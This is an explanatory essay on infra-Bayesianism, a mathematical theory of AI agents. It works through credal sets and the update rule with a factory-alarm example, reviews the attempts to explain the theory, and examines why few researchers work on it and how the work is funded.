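Infra-Bayesianism needs some of its heavy mathematics because the agent may live forever. If someone tosses a fair coin ten times, each sequence has a probability of 1/1,024, and a list of these probabilities describes the distribution completely. If the tosses never end, every single sequence has a probability of zero, so mathematicians instead assign probabilities to sets of sequences, using the rules of measure theory. Theorists also use topology, which defines when two infinite histories are close to each other, to prove that a best policy exists and not just an endless series of slightly better ones.

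Shimi had to go back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages to follow this material. He pointed out that it becomes much simpler if the agent stops after a fixed number of steps, because the number of histories is then finite and a measure is a list of numbers. Each pair (m, b) described earlier, where m is a scaled distribution and b an offset, is such a list with one extra number at the end. For ten coin tosses, each pair is a point in a space with 1,025 dimensions, and linear algebra is enough to work with it. Much of the theory of learning could be written this way too, since a regret bound can be stated for one finite horizon at a time.

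The number of layers is a separate problem. Appel and Kosoy started with sets of environments, but found that different sets could express the same belief. Suppose one environment always shows a 0 and another always shows a 1. Adding a third, which shows a 0 after action A and a 1 after action B, changes nothing for an agent with a fixed plan, because whichever action it plans to take, one of the first two environments already gives the same result. They therefore switched to functions that take a policy and return all the distributions it might lead to. Then they replaced the distributions with pairs and also let m take some negative values, which they told readers matter only in intermediate steps.

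The same belief can also be written in several equivalent ways. It can be a set of pairs, or a function that takes any assignment of rewards to outcomes and returns the worst-case value. A central theorem of the theory is that these two forms carry the same information. Gilboa and Schmeidler described beliefs through an agent's preferences among actions in their version of the update rule, and used neither form.

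The vocabulary has changed too. A reader who moves from the early posts to Gelb's has to translate:

| Early posts | Gelb's posts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp infradistribution | Credal set | A closed convex set of distributions |
| Belief function | Law | A function from policies to sets of distributions |
| Maximin over rewards | Minimax over losses | The same worst-case rule, with the scale reversed |

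Lorxus, who rewrote the theory for mathematically trained readers in 2023, described the original notation as "frequently unclear, unintuitive, or just plain lacking". Appel also kept improving the theory, and a 2022 post announcing the correct topology for its belief objects made a section of an earlier post obsolete.

The proofs also make infra-Bayesianism slow to read. By LessWrong's estimates, the introduction and the first two technical posts take 82 minutes to read, and the five posts containing their proofs take another 153. The proofs use functional analysis, so following them takes longer than estimated.

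### One belief in two forms

A reader who knew no measure theory guessed that an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of distributions, drops any it finds to be impossible, and judges each option by the worst distribution left. The reader suspected that something was missing. The guess is right about the set and the worst case, but wrong about updating.

Suppose a factory owner has a machine with a warning alarm and doesn't know which of two firms made the alarm. Firm 1's alarm sounds on 20% of days and is always right. Firm 2's alarm sounds on 80% of days and is right one time in ten. A day without an alarm is worth 1. On a day with an alarm, stopping the machine is worth 0.5, while keeping it running is worth 0 if there is a fault and 1 if there isn't.

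In its simple form, the owner's belief is a credal set made up of the two firms' distributions and all mixtures of them. Before the day starts, the worst-case values of the two plans for an alarm are

stop: min(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = min(0.9, 0.6) = 0.6

keep running: min(0.8 + 0.2 × 0, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = min(0.8, 0.92) = 0.8

so the owner plans to keep the machine running.

Then the alarm sounds. This could happen with either firm's machine, so it eliminates neither distribution. If the owner simply conditions each distribution on the alarm, stopping guarantees 0.5 and continuing guarantees 0, so the owner abandons the plan. Conditioning discards the fact that the alarm was four times as likely with Firm 2's machine, as well as what the owner stood to gain on days without an alarm.

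The general form keeps both. The belief is now a set of pairs, and the rule is

value(plan) = min over (m, b) of [ m(reward) + b ]

where m(reward) is the expected reward calculated with the scaled distribution m. After the alarm, Firm 1's pair has a total weight of 0.2 and an offset of 0.8, and Firm 2's has a weight of 0.8 and an offset of 0.2. The theory then rescales the set so that a reward of 0 is worth 0 and a reward of 1 is worth 1, which here means subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.8.

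| Pair | Weight of m | Offset b | Stop | Keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Firm 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Worst case | | | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The owner keeps the machine running, as planned.

A credal set is the special case in which every weight is 1 and every offset is 0. No credal set can express the owner's belief after the alarm, because under a credal set, halving all the rewards halves the worst-case value. If running the machine without a fault is worth 0.5 instead of 1, the two pairs give 0.75 and 0.45, so the worst case falls from 0.75 to 0.45, not to 0.375.

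Another kind of generality concerns which distributions belong to a belief. A credal set either contains a distribution or does not, and the agent has a guarantee only in the first case. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* also allows partial membership. Its sets can contain distributions scaled down by a factor, and the degree to which a distribution P belongs is the largest p for which p × P is in the set. If the belief limits the expected loss to V, it follows that

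expected loss under P ≤ V / p

The guarantee weakens gradually as a distribution's degree of membership, p, falls, rather than vanishing at the edge of the set. With V = 0.2, the limit is 0.2 for a full member and 0.4 for a distribution with p = 0.5. If p is 0.2 or less, the limit is at least 1, which guarantees nothing because losses never exceed 1.

### How much of the generality is needed?

Appel and Kosoy went beyond sets of distributions to get a good update rule, but Kosoy is not sure that the theory's guarantees depend on it. Regret bounds apply to complete policies, so proving one need not involve updating. The factory example also supports her doubt, because an owner who settles the whole plan in advance makes the right choice with the credal set alone. The update rule lets the owner wait until the alarm sounds to decide and still make the same choice. As Shimi noted, the agent must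 then also work out what it would have gained in situations that did not happen, which can be difficult.

Later results have mostly supported her view. The regret bounds that she and her colleagues proved from 2024 to 2026 need nothing more general than credal sets, so readers who only want to know what guarantees infra-Bayesian learners have can skip most of the early posts.

Other parts of the theory do use the extra generality. Aryal and colleagues' program stores pairs because it updates as it runs. Gelb's treatment of Newcomb-like problems needs missing probability to represent a contradicted prediction. Kosoy has said that physicalism seems to work better with a type of belief wider than credal sets, although her work on learning pointed towards a narrower one. For a logic based on infra-Bayesian beliefs, she thought that the wider type behaves better when one combines beliefs, but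 that the narrower one might allow efficient algorithms. She did not know whether a single type could serve every purpose.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made a stronger complaint in *$500 Bounty/Contest* in March 2023. He called the theory's language "unnecessarily-abstract" and suspected that the theory was mostly game theory, rederived without acknowledgement. On his reading, the agent and Murphy play an ordinary zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the set of environments is convex because Murphy can choose between two of them at random. A commenter recalled Kosoy saying in person that this view basically works and that she had a result about the equivalence.

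Even the offset has a counterpart in game theory. Poker players can't always find the best play by looking only at the current hand, because an opponent's strategy also depends on what would have happened with other cards. Similarly, the factory owner can't always find the best action without taking quiet days into account.

The translation into game theory still needs some care, because the two theories treat randomness differently. Suppose Murphy wins whenever he correctly guesses whether the agent will say "heads" or "tails". An agent that decides with a fair coin he cannot see wins half the time, but one whose choice he can predict always loses. Game theorists normally let players randomise in private. Appel and Kosoy instead treat a random number generator as part of the environment, where it might be biased or readable by others, so that the theory also covers a tiny robot with no reliable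 source of randomness. Wentworth's sketch also leaves out the prior over laws and the regret bounds, because it describes an agent with a single law. Game theory can replace much of the early vocabulary, but a reader would still need the theory of learning.

### Attempts to explain it

Shimi wrote his guide to orient people before they read the original posts. He suggested either skimming it or spending up to an afternoon on it. Its most useful contribution is probably the simplification to finitely many histories, because it lets readers draw an infradistribution.

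Some people found a spoken explanation easier to follow. One person who replied to Demski thought Kosoy's 2021 interview on AXRP was the first account of the theory they had not given up on. The writer of a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, also said the interview had finally made the posts clear enough to summarise. Filan had offered it as background to the posts, not a substitute for them.

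Several written introductions followed in 2022. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, by the blogger Jan, applied the update rule to one concrete infradistribution. Jan found that when an agent cares a lot about outcomes that its earlier observations make unlikely, its updates become extremely sensitive to outliers. Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* focused on nonrealizability and Newcomb-like problems. A reader asked for an example in which the theory leads to better beliefs, not just better decisions. This was a fair request, because most of the popular examples are about decisions.

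That September, *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) offered problems for readers to solve so that they could reinvent the theory for themselves. Appel, who is Diffractor, thought that people learn and remember more this way than by slogging through the old posts, but admitted that the exercises were short on motivation and uneven in difficulty. Few people had worked through all of the drafts, so there was little feedback for improving them. The index lists no second part. A video series for beginners came out three weeks later and received 140 points on LessWrong, compared with 111 for the original introduction and 22 for the third technical post, which suggests high demand for something easier.

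Wentworth's contest offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory, and readers added $980. According to *Result of the Bounty Contest to Explain Infra-Bayes*, published in May 2023, no entry did exactly what he had asked. He gave 75% of the money, or $1,110, to Matolcsi, who also wrote the fullest critique, for a short account with no mathematics. Wentworth called it the best conceptual explanation he had seen, and the only introduction that used a really different way of thinking from the original. After reading it, he felt he had a decent idea of what the theory does and roughly how. He held back the rest because the account never connected its ideas to the equations.

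Lorxus's version came out that August and had the opposite strengths. It is 28 pages long and assumes some topology, linear algebra and measure theory. Lorxus expected readers to know why nobody can assign a sensible length to every set of numbers between 0 and 1. When someone asked about this, Lorxus mixed up two versions of the proof and had to correct the answer. Another reader couldn't understand either the original posts or the new version.

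In the same discussion, a reader without the mathematics accurately described a credal set in plain words. Someone might bet on rain tomorrow at 9 to 1, and against it at 1 to 3, but refuse both sides of any bet in between. That person believes the chance of rain is between 10% and 25%, and has no opinion beyond that. When another reader urged Lorxus to write a plain explanation, Lorxus replied that it might no longer make sense, because the foundations had changed so much.

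### Gelb's introduction and the missing textbook

The most complete introduction is now *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025), a five-post series that Appel and Kosoy recommend over their own. Gelb begins with the motivation and an ordinary account of reinforcement learning. The next two parts cover learnability, decision processes with uncertain transitions, an algorithm for finding the best policy over a finite number of steps, and the known regret bounds. They also explain the connection to games, as Wentworth had wanted. All of this uses only credal sets. The fifth part introduces more general beliefs, which Newcomb-like problems require.

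The order alone makes the theory easier to learn, and the examples are simpler. To show how a credal set can depend on something, Gelb imagines three people who might each own up to two cats. William certainly has two, Carl certainly does not have two, and nobody knows anything about how many Amalie has. William's set contains one distribution, Carl's contains every distribution that gives two cats a probability of zero, and Amalie's contains every possible distribution.

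Gelb's five posts take 79 minutes to read by LessWrong's estimate, about as long as the original introduction and first two technical posts. Their proofs take 24 minutes, compared with 153 for the original proofs, partly because Gelb leaves some material out. The posts are still not easy. The third part reviews several topologies, and a reader found a slip in one of them. Gelb had described the set of policies as part of a larger space, but the correct construction treats policies as the same if they differ only in situations they never reach.

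The textbook readers hoped for does not seem to have appeared. Around the start of 2022, Appel was working on a "living textbook" that would explain everything from scratch and grow with the theory. When someone asked for a public version, Appel pointed to the exercises. In *Infrabayesianism*, Rogers (2022) told a forum of category theorists that the project behind Demski's advertisement wanted teaching material such as a textbook. In February 2023, Kosoy told Matolcsi that someone was preparing a more readable version of the posts, which might be ready within months, and Matolcsi advised newcomers to wait for it.

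One person who had watched others try to learn the theory worried that Kosoy and Appel kept "overshooting in complexity", and hoped that Appel was testing drafts on readers with different backgrounds. LessWrong's index, which includes posts up to December 2025, lists no textbook. Gelb's series fills much of the gap, but Appel and Kosoy note that their old posts contain some results not covered anywhere else, so readers who need those results still have to learn the obsolete notation.

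## How many people work on it, and why so few?

About twenty-five people have added something to infra-Bayesianism since the start of 2023, but only about three have worked on it steadily.

### Counting the researchers

Matolcsi says Kosoy and Appel did almost all the work in the first few years. Their work from the first posts in August 2020 to his critique in February 2023 amounts to at most five person-years, and probably less, since Kosoy's agenda covers other subjects too. When Filan interviewed her in April 2022, Kosoy was working full-time on AI alignment as a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

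*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimates that the equivalent of three people worked full-time on the learning-theoretic agenda, but names only Kosoy and Appel. The third was probably Gergely Szucs, who has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and began working with Kosoy around the start of 2023. A later estimate was also three, and it names Szucs. Both estimates cover the whole agenda, so the full-time equivalent for infra-Bayesianism alone must be lower.

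Occasional contributors are harder to count. The table below draws on the posts that LessWrong lists under *Infra-Bayesianism* and on the later papers. It includes people who, since January 2023, have published definitions, proofs or long formal arguments about the theory and its close extensions. It leaves out questions, contests, short summaries and independent work such as Wyeth's.

| Author | Years | Subject |
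|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | 2023–2026 | The agenda, bandits, sequence prediction |
| Appel | 2023, 2025 | Robust optimisation, regret bounds |
| Szucs | 2023, 2024 | Quantum mechanics and physicalism |
| Matolcsi | 2023 | Performance guarantees, monotonicity |
| Viktoria Malyasova | 2023 | Games in large populations |
| Lorxus | 2023 | Restatement of the theory, prize entry |
| hannagabor | 2024 | Bargaining between agents |
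| Gelb | 2025 | Learnability, Newcomb-like problems |
| Ogren | 2025 | Physicalism without monotonicity |
| Pathak | 2026 | Efficient bandit learners |

That makes ten people, and only Kosoy, Appel and Szucs appear in more than one calendar year. The table probably misses a few others, because LessWrong's list gives no names for co-written posts. But the table also overstates how many people come up with the ideas. Gelb credits the theorem on repeated Newcomb-like problems to Appel and Kosoy, and the mathematics in Ogren's paper is Kosoy's too.

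The 2026 paper on a working agent, by Aryal and colleagues, adds fifteen people who are not in the table: fourteen equal co-authors and their mentor, Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago. One of the fifteen is independent, and the others come from fourteen different universities. They did the work through SPAR, a part-time programme that matches participants with research mentors. The paper more than doubled the number of contributors, but it is too early to tell how many of the new ones will stay.

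### Attempts to recruit more

The first attempts to bring in more people involved paying for someone to explain the theory. In March 2022, Abram Demski advertised for a good editor who could fully understand the mathematics, including topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis. The next day Rogers shared the advertisement on a forum of category theorists, partly hoping they would spot flaws in the theory's abstractions. The archived thread has no replies. Someone later asked Demski's readers whether the advertisement had led to a hire who produced something, and the reply was "Yes", with no details.

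Kosoy also mentored researchers in a stream of SERI MATS, a fellowship for people entering AI safety. According to MATS's *Agent Foundations*, the stream aimed to describe agents mathematically so that people could build provably aligned ones. Szucs wrote a post on quantum logic there and stayed with the agenda. Matolcsi spent three and a half months in the stream, wrote his critique and decided to look at other approaches first. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023), also from the programme, tries several possible foundations for a logic that Kosoy had sketched and reports that none of them works. Researchers can test an idea like this in a few months, but they need longer to build on it if it fails.

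In September 2022 ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit on whose board Kosoy sat, offered a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the agenda, with a deadline just over a year away. An entry needed a new theorem that was hard to prove, or an unexpected definition with many natural properties. Four judges would each give it up to 4 points, and it needed at least 12 of the 16 to win. ALTER mainly wanted to find people to hire, and it promised no guidance because it was looking for researchers who could manage without much. It received one submission, apparently from Lorxus, and did not award the prize.

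One of Demski's readers had more or less predicted this, writing that they probably wouldn't take on a long, difficult project for the chance of a prize, particularly if the result depended on someone's subjective judgement. An ALTER entrant would have had to learn the theory alone and then prove something new, with no pay unless four judges liked it. Wentworth's much smaller bounty produced a useful entry, but it required only an explanation, and the winner had already spent months on the theory.

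Later efforts started with more basic material. In January 2025, *Announcement* (Szucs and Kōshin, 2025) offered a six-week online course at the level of a university mathematics major, with four hours of teaching a week. It covered the classical learning theory that people need before infra-Bayesianism. The organisers were pleased with the number of applications, and the recordings were published that October in *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment* (Kosoy, 2025). One organiser commented that they had no plans to run the course again.

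In February 2025 Kosoy also proposed a three-month mentorship programme for two to four people, with a stipend, weekly calls and a two-week workshop. She described interest as modest and asked people who had decided against applying what had held them back. One had put off deciding until after the course because they thought it was connected to the programme. Pathak had asked to see the list of projects first, since applying would take a lot of time, and Kosoy added some examples. She then cancelled the programme for lack of funding. Pathak still became her co-author on the 2026 bandit paper, but it is unclear whether this exchange had anything to do with it.

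Since then Kosoy has taken on fellows through PIBBSS, another research fellowship. In January 2026 she told applicants that exceptional fellows might get a paid position with her afterwards, if there was money.

### Who pays for the work

Kosoy and Appel now work together as CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding appeal by Kosoy, asked for money to hire a third researcher for about a year but raised nothing. It reports spending of about $400,000 in the previous year, funded by ARIA, MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery (in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes). MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund gave their grants to Kosoy personally. The UK's AI Security Institute and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving have also supported the agenda.

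These funders have supported two researchers but have not given the group enough money to plan for growth. Even with funding, Kosoy did not expect the new position to be easy to fill. She listed failing to find a suitable person as one of the main risks, along with hiring someone who turned out not to be skilled enough.

The 2024 survey found $123,000 in publicly announced funding for the agenda in 2023–4. It found about $6.4 million and nine full-time researchers for AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The $123,000 figure is probably incomplete, given what CORAL spent in a single year, but the gap is still large.

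### Why has it stayed so small?

Some of the reasons have little to do with infra-Bayesianism. A group of three is normal in this part of AI safety. The same survey estimates that one person works full-time on Byrnes's research into human social instincts, and one to ten on each of several other theoretical programmes.

People with the right skills are also hard to find. Kosoy's 2025 programme was for people at about the level of a doctoral student or postdoc who had already proved original theorems. They had to be seriously interested in AI alignment and at least considering it as a long-term career. She planned to test applicants with several mathematics problems. Few people meet all these conditions, and those who do can usually find work that doesn't require months of reading first.

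The 2026 implementation suggests that how hard it is to start contributing depends on the task. Its fourteen co-authors needed only the finite version of the theory and did not have to prove a regret bound. They could also use Gelb's introductions, which did not exist when Matolcsi was learning the subject. Programming projects may therefore bring in more people than the prize did, though they won't by themselves produce the theorems the agenda needs.

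Lack of money explains the small number of researchers better for recent years than for the early ones. The unclaimed prize is only weak evidence that in 2023 there was money but nobody to take it, because $50,000 is not much for work of this kind. If CORAL's spending was split evenly between its two researchers, the prize would have covered one of them for three months. Lack of money had a more direct effect in 2025, when Kosoy had a programme ready but cancelled it because she couldn't pay for it.

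The lack of results that Matolcsi noted may also have kept newcomers away. He saw little reason beyond Kosoy's hunch to think the approach especially promising, and he believed she would agree that the evidence was not yet strong. Yet he called the output "pretty impressive" for so small a team. Any small research programme can get stuck this way, because a lack of results discourages the researchers who could produce more.

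Later progress gives some support to the view that the problem was too few researchers. With about one more person working full-time, the field produced the regret bounds and the efficient bandit learner within four years. Progress would more likely have stalled if the approach had been a dead end. But nobody can say whether ten researchers would have solved the problem of traps or just proved more bounds of the same kind.

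Some capable people looked at the theory and decided not to work on it. A mathematician who replied to Demski's advertisement had become less excited about rigorous work on alignment. They had given up on the existing posts, couldn't tell whether the theory was worth their time, and suggested that good pay might persuade people who were undecided. Better textbooks would help this reader, but not the commenter who criticised the Nirvana trick. After a long exchange with Kosoy, that commenter concluded that their philosophical approaches differed too much for a closer study to be worthwhile.

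Short timelines could also put people off, since a theory that needs decades is of little use if dangerous AI arrives in a few years. Matolcsi makes this kind of argument, expecting opaque training methods to produce dangerous AI before the theory is ready. It is hard to tell how many potential recruits this has deterred, because the people who explained their decisions mostly gave other reasons. Kosoy draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger, calling the agenda "our last best chance" of solving the technical problem and saying that it needs more researchers.

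Finally, the theory was developed on internet forums, where academic learning theorists were unlikely to find it. This has begun to change. In November and December 2025 Kosoy gave seven talks in a six-week programme on AI safety at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, whose organisers wrote that many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point". Pathak, of the University of Waterloo, also lectured in the programme. The listed titles and abstracts of Kosoy's talks refer to imprecise probability and robust bandits, which learning theorists already know, and never use the word "infra-Bayesianism". Aryal and colleagues presented their agent to a similar audience at a workshop of a 2026 reinforcement learning conference.

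This overlap also makes the headcount somewhat misleading, because the count leaves out people like Tian and colleagues, who proved a relevant theorem without using the theory's name. Many more people do that kind of research than work on infra-Bayesianism, but most of them are not working on Kosoy's problems.

### Should a newcomer join?

Matolcsi advised new researchers to work on other topics. He wrote that those who still cared about embedded agency should pick a problem and try to build their own theory before reading Kosoy's. They would probably fail, but they might find a framework that gives stronger results sooner, and if not, they would better understand why infra-Bayesianism takes the form it does. He regretted not having spent at least a few weeks on such an attempt himself. He suggested a shorter attempt for nonrealizability, because infra-Bayesianism might have real insights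 there. He recommended starting on the questions behind physicalism without looking much at the existing theory, since he saw no strong reason why the answer should involve infra-Bayesianism.

He also warned about motives for choosing this research. He had applied to Kosoy's stream because he was a pure mathematician and this was the alignment research closest to his training. He met others who had done the same, and compared himself to a man with only a hammer, desperately looking for nails. He did not think this applied to Kosoy. He thought she would switch to programming or philosophy if she thought either was more important.

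The warning is fair, but skill matters too. Someone who can prove hard theorems may contribute more to a programme they consider fairly promising than to a better one where they would be a mediocre engineer. The mistake is to choose a programme because it fits one's skills without judging whether it can succeed. A newcomer can form that judgement by working alone on one of the problems for a few weeks, which takes none of an established researcher's time.

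The advice to develop a separate theory is harder to follow than it was in 2023, because a newcomer can now read Gelb and choose a project from Kosoy's list. Most of these projects involve working out an existing idea in more detail and perhaps proving some basic results about it. That is an easier way to start, but people who take it are less likely to develop the alternative that Matolcsi hoped for.
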